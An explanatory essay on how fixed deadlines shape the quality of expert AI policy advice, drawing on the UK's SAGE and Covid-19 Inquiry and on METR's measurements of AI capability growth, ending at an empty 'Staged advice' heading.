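# Rapid expert task forces and the quality of AI policy advice

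## What rapid task forces are and what makes their advice good

A rapid task force is a temporary advisory group that works to a fixed deadline of roughly six months or less. Governments increasingly ask such groups for advice on artificial intelligence (AI). The deadline may distort that advice by affecting which risks get attention, whom the group consults, and how it records disagreement among its members. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day countdown. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

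### Four forms of advice

Advisory committees last anywhere from days to decades, according to the survey in *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018). A rapid task force is among the shorter-lived. Usually a single office-holder, a president, minister or agency head, sets it up, names its members and writes its terms of reference, which set out what the group must answer, by when and for whom. The group delivers a report, normally with recommendations, and dissolves. During the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, for instance, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a group on disinfecting aircraft, which ended once its advice was out. Temporary groups can produce a lot of advice. The report that an AI task force of the US House of Representatives released in December 2024 contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations (House Science Committee,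 2026).

A royal commission is a public inquiry that the Crown appoints, in practice on the government's advice, in countries like Britain, Canada and Australia. It usually has legal powers to take evidence and a term of one year or more, and it publishes its findings and recommendations at the end. Republics hold similar public inquiries. A long term does not always mean that the convener wanted the evidence weighed more carefully. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, interviewed 35 senior WHO staff and noted that the organisation's high-level commissions typically take longer than its other committees, but tend to exist to push a subject up the political agenda.

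A standing scientific panel lasts beyond any single question. A parliament, ministry or international organisation appoints its members for fixed terms, and the panel reports at intervals. One example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation and expects a yearly synthesis of existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Secretary-General said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the members serve for three years and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.

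A public consultation has no members. A government department publishes questions, accepts replies from anyone until a closing date, and then usually publishes a summary of the replies. The time between publishing the questions and the closing date is the consultation window, commonly a few weeks to about three months. The department receives separate opinions that nobody in the process has to reconcile, whereas in the other three forms that is the members' job.

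### What counts as good advice

Nobody can wait years to learn whether a group was right, and the outcome would be a poor judge anyway. A group that put the chance of some harm at one in five made no mistake if the harm then happened. Quality has to rest on things that someone can check when the report comes out:

- Accuracy given the evidence of the day. The factual statements agree with the research available when the group signed, whatever later research found.
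- Coverage of risks. The report deals with the risks that informed outsiders would have listed on the same date, or gives a reason for leaving one out.
- Breadth of sources. The people and documents behind the findings come from several disciplines and interests, including the people who would bear the harm.
- Honest statement of uncertainty and disagreement. The text conveys how sure the members were, and where they differed.
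- Usefulness by the date of the decision. The report arrived in time and addressed the choice that the decision-maker actually faced.

An auditor can check most of this from the report, its references and a list of the people consulted. Disagreement is harder to check because a report that omits a dispute looks the same as one from a group that had none, so the auditor also needs drafts, minutes or the members' own accounts.

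A short deadline helps make advice useful. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. A thorough report that comes out a month after a vote cannot inform that vote. A 120-day report is therefore fairly compared with whatever the government would have had on day 120 without it, which is perhaps a memo from officials and some briefings from companies, and seldom a finished royal commission report.

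The list deliberately omits whether the government follows the advice, since ministers can adopt a bad report because it suits them. One official told Gopinathan and colleagues that an organisation sometimes convenes a committee for political cover rather than technical input, and in such a case adoption is no sign of quality.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Scholars of science advice mostly use a different set of criteria, taken from research on environmental policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that information influences decisions only if its audiences find it salient, credible and legitimate. Salience is relevance to the choice at hand, and it includes timing, since information can come too early as well as too late. Credibility is the audience's belief that the information is scientifically plausible and technically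 adequate. Legitimacy is the belief that the process was unbiased and fair, which people judge by who took part and how they were chosen. The same team repeated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the article that later writers commonly cite.

Advice has to meet a minimum on each of the three, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had eminent scientists behind it, but it did not address the questions governments were asking, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the standing UN body on climate science, participants from developing countries objected that the process lacked scientists and perspectives from their countries.

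Improving advice on one criterion can also weaken it on another. If officials sit in on the scoping, the advice becomes more salient because the experts are more likely to answer the right question, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility but risks producing a report that nobody needs. Inviting many more groups makes the process fairer but can change the question so much that the original audience no longer recognises it. Cash and colleagues admitted that they had found no formula for balancing the criteria. Their most detailed example of success is a groundwater model in southwest Nebraska, which farmers, university researchers and state and federal scientists built together, with a local water manager and a county adviser as go-betweens. That collaboration began in the 1970s. A task force with 120 days cannot build such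 relationships and has to rely on those its members and staff already have.

*Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) describes a trade-off between speed and quality. Peer review, wide participation and the search for consensus all take time, so a body that answers quickly tends to gain relevance but lose some credibility and legitimacy. The paper's clearest case is TEEB, an international study of the economics of ecosystems. Policy-makers wanted figures in euros before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. One participant recalled that it was sometimes hard to put science behind what they expected, but thought the pressure had made the messages more relevant. The early success also strengthened the scientists' position, and later in the project they could be more cautious and say more about uncertainty. The harm from haste in TEEB was therefore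 partly temporary, but a task force that dissolves after one report cannot count on a later chance to repair it.

This evidence is only suggestive. It consists of recollections from two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all on biodiversity. Nobody compared the hurried reports with slower ones on the same subject. An example from the workshops also points the other way. The IPCC had an established review process, but its 2007 report contained an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

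Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, criticize the framework's concepts as hazy. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on more than seventy interviews in the urban water sector, treats the three criteria as mainly a scientists' view and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. A more basic problem for judging rapid advice is that salience, credibility and legitimacy, as Cash and colleagues define them, are perceptions. A famous chair can make a careless report credible, and a deadline that damages the content may not change how people perceive it. The three criteria explain well why advice gets used or ignored and what a convener gives up for speed, but the checkable list is better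 for judging whether the advice is sound.

### Three suspected distortions

People who distrust rapid advice tend to say that it is "rushed", which nobody can test. The suspicion contains three separate claims, each of which could turn out false:

1. On coverage: given the same question, a group with less time addresses a smaller share of the risks on an independently compiled list, and the missing ones are disproportionately slow, diffuse or thinly researched. If short and long inquiries leave out the same risks, the claim fails.
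2. On consultation: a group with less time draws more of its evidence from people whom its members already know and from organisations with staff ready to reply. Fewer contributors would prove little. The distortion lies in a changed mix, and a sprint in which members consult their own networks, as in the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* of 2025, is an obvious place to look for it.
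3. On dissent, meaning a member's stated disagreement with a finding or recommendation: a group with less time publishes a smaller share of the disagreements that its members hold when they sign. A test needs a confidential survey of the members to set beside the printed text. Counting minority reports, the signed texts in which dissenters give their reasons, will not do, since a count of zero fits both harmony and suppression.

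The effect on dissent could even be the opposite of the one claimed. Groux and colleagues point out that a consensus rule lets members who represent a government or an industry veto advice against their interests. Under that rule, an approaching deadline probably strengthens members who are willing to hold out. Under majority voting, it seems just as likely to weaken them, because a group with no time left to negotiate wording may finish fastest by publishing a dissent.

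### Why the deadline is hard to isolate

Besides having less time than slow groups, rushed groups often have a narrow mandate, members whom one person picked, and closed meetings. Each of these could produce the suspected distortions even without time pressure. For example, a group told to look at three risks will cover three risks no matter how much time it has.

The emergency committee that advised WHO on the 2009 influenza pandemic dealt with an urgent question, and WHO kept its members' names private. When the *British Medical Journal* criticised the lack of disclosure in 2010, the Director-General replied that secrecy had protected the experts from commercial and other influence. A later review found no evidence of commercial influence but recommended that WHO disclose members' identities and relevant interests when they are appointed. The complaint was about secrecy, and the reason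 WHO gave for it had nothing to do with speed, so it would be a mistake to attribute the problem to the deadline.

Inexperience can also make it hard to tell whether haste caused a problem. Austria's new science council began drafting recommendations for the next government in late 2023, almost as soon as it was set up, with an election due the following year. Buntfuß and König (2026), in *Quality Management in Science Advice*, report that its secretariat ended up finding references to fit a text that was already written, when the evidence should have come before the conclusions. Both men work for the council, and their account relies on the memory of one of them. They blame limited time and resources, but also the lack of any procedures at the start. An older council might have met the same deadline without trouble.

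The UN's AI panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released its preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. Xinhua reports that the document covers seven domains, including economic effects, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The American task force happens to have 120 days as well, but the requested risk report covers three areas, and the task force's members include serving officials who answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If the American advice includes little about jobs or children, the 120-day limit cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose, because the task force must recommend policy, which is harder than summarising research as the 40-member UN panel does.

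The deadline may itself cause the narrow mandate. A convener with four months might sensibly pick three topics and call people already known to be available. An analyst who compares only groups with equally narrow mandates therefore leaves out part of the deadline's effect. A minister who can change only the deadline needs to know its total effect, including any changes it causes in the mandate and membership, while one who can also fix those needs to know how much damage remains once they are sound.

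The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a government drew several groups at random from one pool of experts, gave them identical terms of reference, staff and rules on openness, and assigned some of them six weeks and the others a year. The experiment would also have to distinguish calendar time from working time. Ten people who work full time for 120 calendar days put in about 850 working days, while ten who meet for two days a month over eighteen months put in 360. The slower group has less time to think, but outsiders have far more time to reply, so working time and calendar time could have quite different effects on coverage and consultation.

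No government is likely to run that experiment on a live policy question, and existing research on committee design is thin. Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design*, searched seven databases, found 1,895 systematic reviews, and could use six. Laboratory studies can assign time limits at random, but their tasks are small and the stakes are low. Outside the laboratory, the most informative cases are those in which only the deadline changes, as when an early election cuts short an inquiry whose members and mandate were already fixed, or a parliament grants an extension. Comparing a group's interim and final reports comes close, provided that the assessor judges each report against the evidence available when it was written. Otherwise, a risk that researchers discovered between the two reports would count as one that the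 group had missed because it was rushed.

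## What evaluations of COVID-19 advisory groups found

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted scientific advice within days, often from groups that had not existed a month before. The British case is unusually well documented because a public inquiry with legal powers has gone through minutes, emails and notebooks of the people who gave and received the advice. The second of its ten investigations heard 166 witnesses, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

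The main British group was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). It was not strictly a rapid task force, because it had no fixed deadline. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, according to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry chair's report on that second investigation. But governments had until then used SAGE for short emergencies, its chairs put it together in a hurry, and it often had to answer within days. Its rushed first months can also be compared with its later work, although time pressure was not the only difference, since the data, staffing and procedures also improved.

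### How SAGE worked

COBR, the structure through which the UK government manages crises, normally activates SAGE. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, called a precautionary meeting for 22 January 2020 without waiting for COBR. He chaired it with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, who was co-chair because this was a health emergency. SAGE has no permanent members, so the two men drew up the first list of invitees with the secretariat, a team in the Government Office for Science. They wanted people who had modelled epidemics, or had worked in other sciences during emergencies such as Ebola.

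Participants received an emailed invitation with a provisional agenda. They had to declare conflicts of interest and were unpaid. Attendance varied with the questions under discussion, and more than 350 scientists contributed over the two years. Officials from the Treasury, the prime minister's office and other departments attended as observers, who could ask questions but did not join the debate. Sub-groups such as SPI-M-O, which modelled the epidemic, and SPI-B, which advised on behaviour, did much of the detailed work. SAGE also referred questions to NERVTAG, a separate standing committee of the health department on new respiratory viruses.

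Those questions came mainly by the official route, from the Cabinet Office. The secretariat that served COBR sent them at first, and a dedicated Covid-19 Taskforce took over in May 2020. Departments also put questions directly to the sub-groups, and the modellers often brought analyses that nobody had requested.

The secretariat wrote minutes of each SAGE meeting, which went round the government as SAGE's official advice once the co-chairs had approved them. They gave a consensus statement and did not attribute comments to individuals. SAGE adopted this format because Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response had recommended that ministers receive one rounded statement of the science. Whitty said the aim was to give a central view of the science and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it. In the minutes of 17 September 2020, for example, SAGE stated with high confidence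 that hospital admissions were rising, and with moderate confidence that the virus was spreading faster than the latest estimates showed. According to the Government Office for Science, Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to COBR and briefed ministers before the minutes were ready.

The public had to wait longer for SAGE's advice. The UK Government (2026) acknowledged in its response to the inquiry that publication began on 29 May 2020, more than four months after SAGE's first meeting.

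Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set up groups of their own, largely to fit SAGE's advice to local conditions. All four groups faced the same virus but differed in design, which allows a rough comparison under similar pressure. Hallett describes them as follows:

| Group | Active from | Membership | Source of questions | How ministers learned of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 22 January 2020 | Chairs and secretariat invited experts | Mainly the Cabinet Office, with some work that sub-groups started themselves | Oral briefings and observers' reports, while the minutes gave the consensus |
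| Scottish Government Covid-19 Advisory Group | March 2020 | Chief Medical Officer invited experts, through existing networks | About 80% from the Scottish Government | Written advice stated any lack of consensus |
| Technical Advisory Group, Wales | End of March 2020 | Experts from several fields, though some members found it too uniform | Ad hoc requests, with a formal process from March 2021 | Advice noted any failure to agree |
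| Strategic Intelligence Group, Northern Ireland | 27 April 2020 | Health department's chief scientific adviser picked members | No direct requests from the Northern Ireland Executive | Chief Medical Officer's briefings gave a range of estimates |

### A favourable overall verdict

Hallett concluded that SAGE worked well under intense pressure and needs no fundamental change. In *Module 2 Report*, her publication-day statement, she praised high-quality advice given "at extreme pace". She named three constraints on SAGE: the breadth and duration of its task, the government's failure to state clear objectives, and ministers' repeated claim to be "following the science". She did not list short deadlines, and duration is closer to the opposite problem, since a body meant for brief emergencies had to keep going for two years.

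The Institute for Government, a London think tank, had made a similar argument as the vaccine rollout began. It accepted that epidemiologists and modellers often dominated SAGE's discussions, but thought chaotic decision-making at the top of government was the greater problem because it affected how SAGE received its questions and how participants understood what their answers were used for.

Despite the praise, key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, the BBC reported. Vallance said the scientists had been wrong to think they could adjust restrictions short of a lockdown precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. GO-Science, which runs SAGE and was defending its own record, asked the inquiry to judge such errors by the evidence available in early March 2020.

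### Which risks and options the advice covered

The most consequential gap in SAGE's early work concerned lockdown. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in the modelling sub-group, told the inquiry that the modellers were slow to work through lockdown policies in detail. Nobody had told them to leave lockdown out, but they did not know whether ministers would accept such radical measures, so in early March they spent less time on them than they should have. Hallett blamed the government for not stating its objectives and limits. A few more weeks might have given the modellers time to study lockdown, but a clear instruction from ministers could have got them to work on it at once.

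SAGE also gave no view on what restrictions would cost the economy. Its remit was science, and Whitty told the inquiry that he and his colleagues lacked the competence to give ministers a central view on economics. Ministers announced "Eat Out to Help Out", a restaurant discount scheme, in July 2020 without consulting SAGE or Vallance, and did not ask SAGE about the three-tier system of local restrictions before introducing it in October.

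The questions ministers did ask were often badly framed. Vallance found many too detailed for the available evidence, while NERVTAG's chair found some of those he received too broad and SPI-B's chair called some of the early ones vague. Scientists then had to find out what the questioner wanted, which delayed their answers. Short deadlines also caused some problems. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on how the virus spreads in buildings and other environments, recalled requests from the Cabinet Office with "almost impossible timescales". Hallett proposed screening and ranking the requests, and Whitty likewise thought that an early central clearing house would have helped, but neither called for longer deadlines for everything.

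GO-Science cited the 2021 plan for leaving lockdown as an example of a good commission. By then the government had decided what it wanted to achieve, and it had much better data on hospital admissions and deaths by age. The advisers had learned that they needed about five weeks between steps to see how infections responded. The example fits the view that better questions produce better advice, but the data and the available time had also improved.

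Slow committees also left out important risks. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (July 2024), examined the advice that governments received in the years before the pandemic, much of it from standing committees that were not working under emergency pressure. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, the health department never asked his members to consider any pandemic other than influenza. The chair of NERVTAG said that officials set the content of its meetings and did not encourage members to look beyond it. In effect, the UK prepared only for an influenza pandemic, and nobody properly considered in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work.

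Wendy Barclay, a virologist on NERVTAG, nevertheless attributed the omission to a lack of time. She said ministers and officials had filled the committee's agendas, which left members no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. A committee that lasts for years can evidently have as little spare time as one with six weeks if its sponsor sets the agenda for every meeting.

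The witnesses disagreed about how far advisers should go beyond the government's questions. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG until 2017, held that a government committee should answer only the questions it receives. Whitty preferred that advisers spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on matters it had not raised, with the chair deciding the exact split. The inquiry sided with Whitty and wanted scientific advisers to act as "licensed dissidents". The Scottish group came close to his ratio during the emergency. Its chair estimated that the government had commissioned about 80% of its advice, and the group offered unprompted advice eight times, on subjects from testing to risk communication. So time pressure did not prevent a group from raising its own topics when its rules allowed it.

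Across both reports, the inquiry blamed gaps in coverage mainly on the questions asked and on poor preparation. It also found that committees had too little time for deeper thought, but that criticism was about advice given before the pandemic, when nobody was working to an emergency deadline.

### How the chairs found their experts

There is stronger evidence that haste harmed the choice of participants. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already "known" and accepted that this put diversity at risk. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B from April 2020, said that early on the group lacked the time and staff to search systematically for a wide and representative membership or to run a formal selection. Her account closely matches the suspicion that short deadlines lead chairs to rely on their own contacts.

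Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, saw the effect in SPI-M-O, where Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated. He thought a broader group would have given more robust advice. Danon worked at neither institution, which may have made him more critical. His judgment is also hard to verify without knowing what a broader group would have concluded from the same data in the same weeks.

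Yardley described a second filter, which was that only people who could free up a lot of time from work and home commitments could contribute much. Inviting a wider range of people does not remove this filter, because those without the time will decline or contribute little. Universities could claim the cost of replacing staff who worked enough hours for SAGE, but Hallett wanted standard terms that include payment for participants whose advisory work takes them away from their main job. The UK Government has promised revised terms by 2027, with guidance on when employers may receive compensation.

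Some exclusions had little to do with speed. The first SAGE invitation for Wales went to its general chief scientific adviser, who did not cover health and did not attend. Rob Orford, its health adviser, had queried this arrangement in August 2019 and first sat in on a SAGE meeting on 11 February 2020. Northern Ireland had no advisory group to interpret SAGE's papers until the health department's chief scientific adviser returned from sick leave and set one up. The Scottish group had no specialist in health economics or ethics, and nobody who directly represented vulnerable people.

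Hallett treated narrow recruitment largely as a failure to prepare. She recommended that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts willing to serve in an emergency and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. If officials search for experts in advance, a chair with two days to recruit members can still choose from a wide list. On this view, the damage came from choosing members in a hurry, and better preparation would have prevented much of it.

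The government accepted the register more readily than the open calls. It replied in March 2026 that a register already existed and that it would improve the selection process during the year. It described open calls as a "longer-term ambition", because assessing a large pool of applicants would require staff and the pool might be too unwieldy to use in a crisis. It added that no register can cover every emergency, so officials will still have to find some people at short notice.

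The later history of SAGE fits the idea that haste had narrowed the initial choice of participants. According to an official paper on the lessons of SAGE, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), participants became more diverse in background and discipline as the response went on. But SAGE was also taking on new subjects, such as ethnicity and children, and needed different people for them. Whitty warned against pushing diversity too far, because a group with every possible representative would be impossibly large and leave less room to challenge the science. Hallett accepted this danger but still wanted a better balance of participants.

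### What happened to disagreement

Hallett found that SAGE's minutes excluded minority opinions, some of which could have been significant. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who took part in SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers policy toward one course of action. Someone who read only the minutes could also assume that every expert present agreed with what they recorded.

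Whitty called this a potential weakness but said that ministers could also learn the range of opinion from the briefings he and Vallance gave to the prime minister and others, and from observers whom departments could send to hear the debate. Hallett was only partly persuaded. The briefings helped those who attended or could get an account of them, and she thought it unclear whether officials generally felt able to challenge a consensus statement after hearing the discussion that produced it.

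In SAGE's defence, GO-Science also argued that a longer and more detailed record would have taken more time to write without necessarily telling ministers more, and that busy people would have been no more likely to read it. It described the discussions as peer review in real time. The modellers' motto was "tell me why I am wrong", which GO-Science considered the opposite of groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to agree without testing the alternatives. Many participants supported this account. It may well be correct about the meetings, but Woolhouse's main complaint was about the written advice that reached ministers, which can hide disagreement even when the group has argued fiercely.

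Speed does not explain the consensus format very well, because the consensus rule, which came from Hine's review after the swine flu emergency, made SAGE slower. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, put the delay at no more than two days, and Hallett thought this worthwhile for a view that several disciplines had worked out together. The Scottish and Welsh groups also sought consensus, but their rule was to say so when they had not reached it, which takes little time. Such a note matters most when the person who briefs ministers has missed the discussion, and Gregor Smith, Scotland's Chief Medical Officer for most of 2020, attended only 8 of his group's 40 meetings that year. But his office preferred to advise from the "centre ground" of scientific opinion, and officials thought it unhelpful to show ministers many conflicting views, so the note could be left out of the advice ministers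 received.

SAGE had one quick way to record doubt, attaching a confidence rating to a statement, but used it only occasionally. Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have been more disciplined about using the ratings from the start.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main findings on groupthink concern the years before the pandemic. Many witnesses in its first investigation blamed groupthink for the country's poor preparation, including a former prime minister, two former ministers who had served as health secretary or chancellor, and a former chief medical officer. Two witnesses rejected the idea. The inquiry found that the health department, the Cabinet Office and the devolved administrations had come to share three mistaken beliefs: that the UK was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough, and that nobody needed to examine measures such as lockdowns in advance. It concluded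 that groupthink was at least part of the cause, and that it affected officials and ministers as much as experts. A 2021 House of Commons report also found that official advice met too little challenge from a wider range of experts.

The inquiry itself recognised a weakness in this evidence, which is that "groupthink" on its own only describes an outcome. Witnesses can easily apply the word to a shared mistake in hindsight, but a committee that nobody had asked about coronaviruses would have looked much the same from outside. Still, these beliefs lasted for years, so a short deadline cannot have been necessary for them. The inquiry recommended regular use of red teams, groups of outsiders who test a plan's assumptions, and urged ministers to ask their advisers to "tell me about the debate". Whitty objected that ministers cannot sensibly choose between competing scientific views in the middle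 of an emergency. The inquiry conceded that this may be true in a crisis, but said it was not true in the quieter years when governments prepare for one.

Publication would have let outside scientists spot a missing argument. Hallett recommended that governments publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity, unless reasons such as national security prevent it. Publication also harmed scientists, according to evidence from Stuart Wainwright, a former director of the Government Office for Science, reported in openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. In a press survey of scientific advisers in late 2021, three quarters of respondents reported significant abuse, ranging from online attacks to death threats. The UK Government says it will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but the government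 of the day will decide whether publication might do harm.

### What a week's delay cost

Slow decisions also did great harm. About 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the UK had locked down on or just after 16 March instead of on 23 March, according to modelling that the inquiry relied on. Hallett gave the reduction as 48%, which implies roughly 48,000 deaths in that first wave. Because the figure is an estimate of what would have happened under an earlier lockdown, its rough size is more reliable than the exact number.

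It measures the delay in a decision, for which Hallett held the four governments responsible. She called February 2020 "a lost month". By mid-March they had clear and compelling advice to act. The advice may still account for some of the lost time, because the modellers turned to lockdown so late. Hurried advice that omits an option can slow a decision if ministers discover that option only when they need it.

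The estimate also gives some idea of how many deaths Medley's two days might add at the worst moment. If each day of waiting raised the number of deaths by the same percentage, two days between 16 and 23 March would correspond to between 5,000 and 8,000 deaths, with later days adding more. SAGE probably avoided most of this harm, because Vallance and Whitty briefed ministers without waiting for the written consensus. However, few policy problems grow exponentially from one day to the next, and where the harm builds up over years, taking two more days to record a disagreement would add very little to it.

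## Deciding whether a rapid group is suitable and how long to give it

A rapid task force suits a decision when there is a real deadline, the government can reverse the decision later, and researchers have already gathered most of the evidence. If the decision is hard to reverse, or people disagree about its aims, asking for quick advice first and a revised version later usually works better. A long inquiry with legal powers makes most sense for reconstructing past events, because those events do not change during the inquiry.

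### Five questions, in order

The convener sets the deadline first because it rules out any form of advice that cannot meet it. To do this, the convener takes the date of the vote, budget or summit that the advice must inform and subtracts the time officials need to read the report and turn it into a proposal. That reading time is easy to forget. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the UN panel released its first report on 1 July 2026 to inform a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that opened in Geneva on 6 July. Delegates therefore had five days to read it. If there is no such event, the convener can move the deadline when the later questions call for more time.

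The next consideration is how easily the government could reverse the decision. Hurried advice does less damage if parliament can amend the policy a year later, so a reporting rule with an expiry date needs less preparation than a new regulator. But doing nothing can also be irreversible. Some developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Second Key Update* that people can then use and modify these models without the developer's oversight. A government that spends two years deciding whether to restrict such releases cannot retrieve the models released in the meantime.

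The UN panel warned that clear evidence may come too late. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the conflict between this risk and the risk that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. Where both the policy and the harm are hard to reverse, a sensible compromise is to adopt a temporary measure based on rapid advice, with a fuller report due before the measure expires.

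The convener should then ask how far people disagree about values, since more evidence will not settle such disputes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% were worried and 17% pessimistic about generative AI, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited. Someone who hopes for better medicine and someone who fears for a job may accept the same facts and still want different laws. A rapid group can set out the options and who would gain or lose from each. To recommend one, it needs time to hear from those likely to lose, and extra months help only if the group uses them for this.

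The fourth question is how much evidence exists and whether waiting will produce more. A rapid group with good staff can summarise a large body of published research. When there is little research, a year-long inquiry helps if it can commission studies or compel companies to hand over documents. Otherwise it may report later with much the same thin evidence. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI evaluation was immature and recommended policies that would generate evidence.

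Finally, a standing body might be able to answer instead, so the convener would not need to appoint anyone. The UN panel plans short briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports. The next annual report is meant to inform a meeting in May 2027. But a panel that summarises research will not choose a national policy, so a government may want to divide the work. The American AI task force did something like this. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for its risk report, Gold reported. This saves recruiting a second set of scientists, but the task force must still allow time to use what the council sends.

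The answers point to one of four forms:

| Situation | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| A factual question within the field of an existing body | Standing body |
| A fixed date within six months, a policy that is easy to amend, and plenty of published evidence | Rapid task force |
| A fixed date, but a policy or harm that is hard to reverse, or a dispute about values | Staged advice, with a first version by the date and a fuller one later |
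| No fixed date, and disputed past events that witnesses may not want to discuss | Long inquiry with legal powers |

### What a long inquiry can add

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had the legal powers and time to find out what SAGE's minutes had left out. A 120-day group without such powers would have had to rely on published papers and people willing to talk.

The powers and the length are separate advantages. A government could give a short inquiry the same right to demand documents, but it would still take time to read them and to give people the inquiry intends to criticise a fair chance to reply.

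The inquiry published its findings on emergency advice more than five years after SAGE first met about Covid-19, and none of its lessons would have been available for an emergency in 2023. The inquiry reduced this problem by publishing in stages. Its report on preparedness came out more than a year before the one on emergency advice.

When an inquiry examines a pandemic response that has ended, the main drawback of such a delay is that governments learn late. An inquiry into current AI has the further problem that the technology changes before the inquiry reports.

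### What delay costs in AI

In March 2020, infections were growing so fast that a week's delay led to thousands of deaths. AI abilities also seem to grow exponentially, although over months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

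If the trend holds, the horizon after *T* months is 2^(*T*/3.6) times its starting length. A 120-day group lasts 3.9 months, so the horizon slightly more than doubles by the time the group finishes. Over a one-year inquiry, the horizon grows tenfold. The table also shows what happens if the true doubling time is twice as long.

| Time until the report | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7.2 months |
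|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 10 times |

In October 2025, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the leading time horizon at just over two hours. An inquiry that opened that month and took a little over a year would have reported when the figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a report that still relied on the first would have been badly out of date.

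Any single horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR also warned that the measure does not show how long an AI can work independently. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Some assumptions moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put a year's growth between 8 and 13 times. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

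A more serious objection is that these tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. For the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

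How much this matters depends on the convener's question. Advice on jobs should rest on how AI performs in real workplaces, where a year's delay may do less harm than the table suggests. Advice on cyberattacks has to consider the most a determined user can get from a model, so it is safer to assume the faster trend.

A long inquiry can avoid some of the damage by updating its evidence shortly before it reports. The evidence's age depends on when the group stopped collecting it, which may be long after the first meeting. A 120-day group that stops on day 45 publishes evidence that is 75 days old, and at METR's rate the horizon has grown by 60% since then. A one-year inquiry that keeps collecting until a month before publication has fresher evidence. But the government will still have gone a year without advice, and the inquiry's terms of reference may by then cover the wrong things.

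### Staged advice

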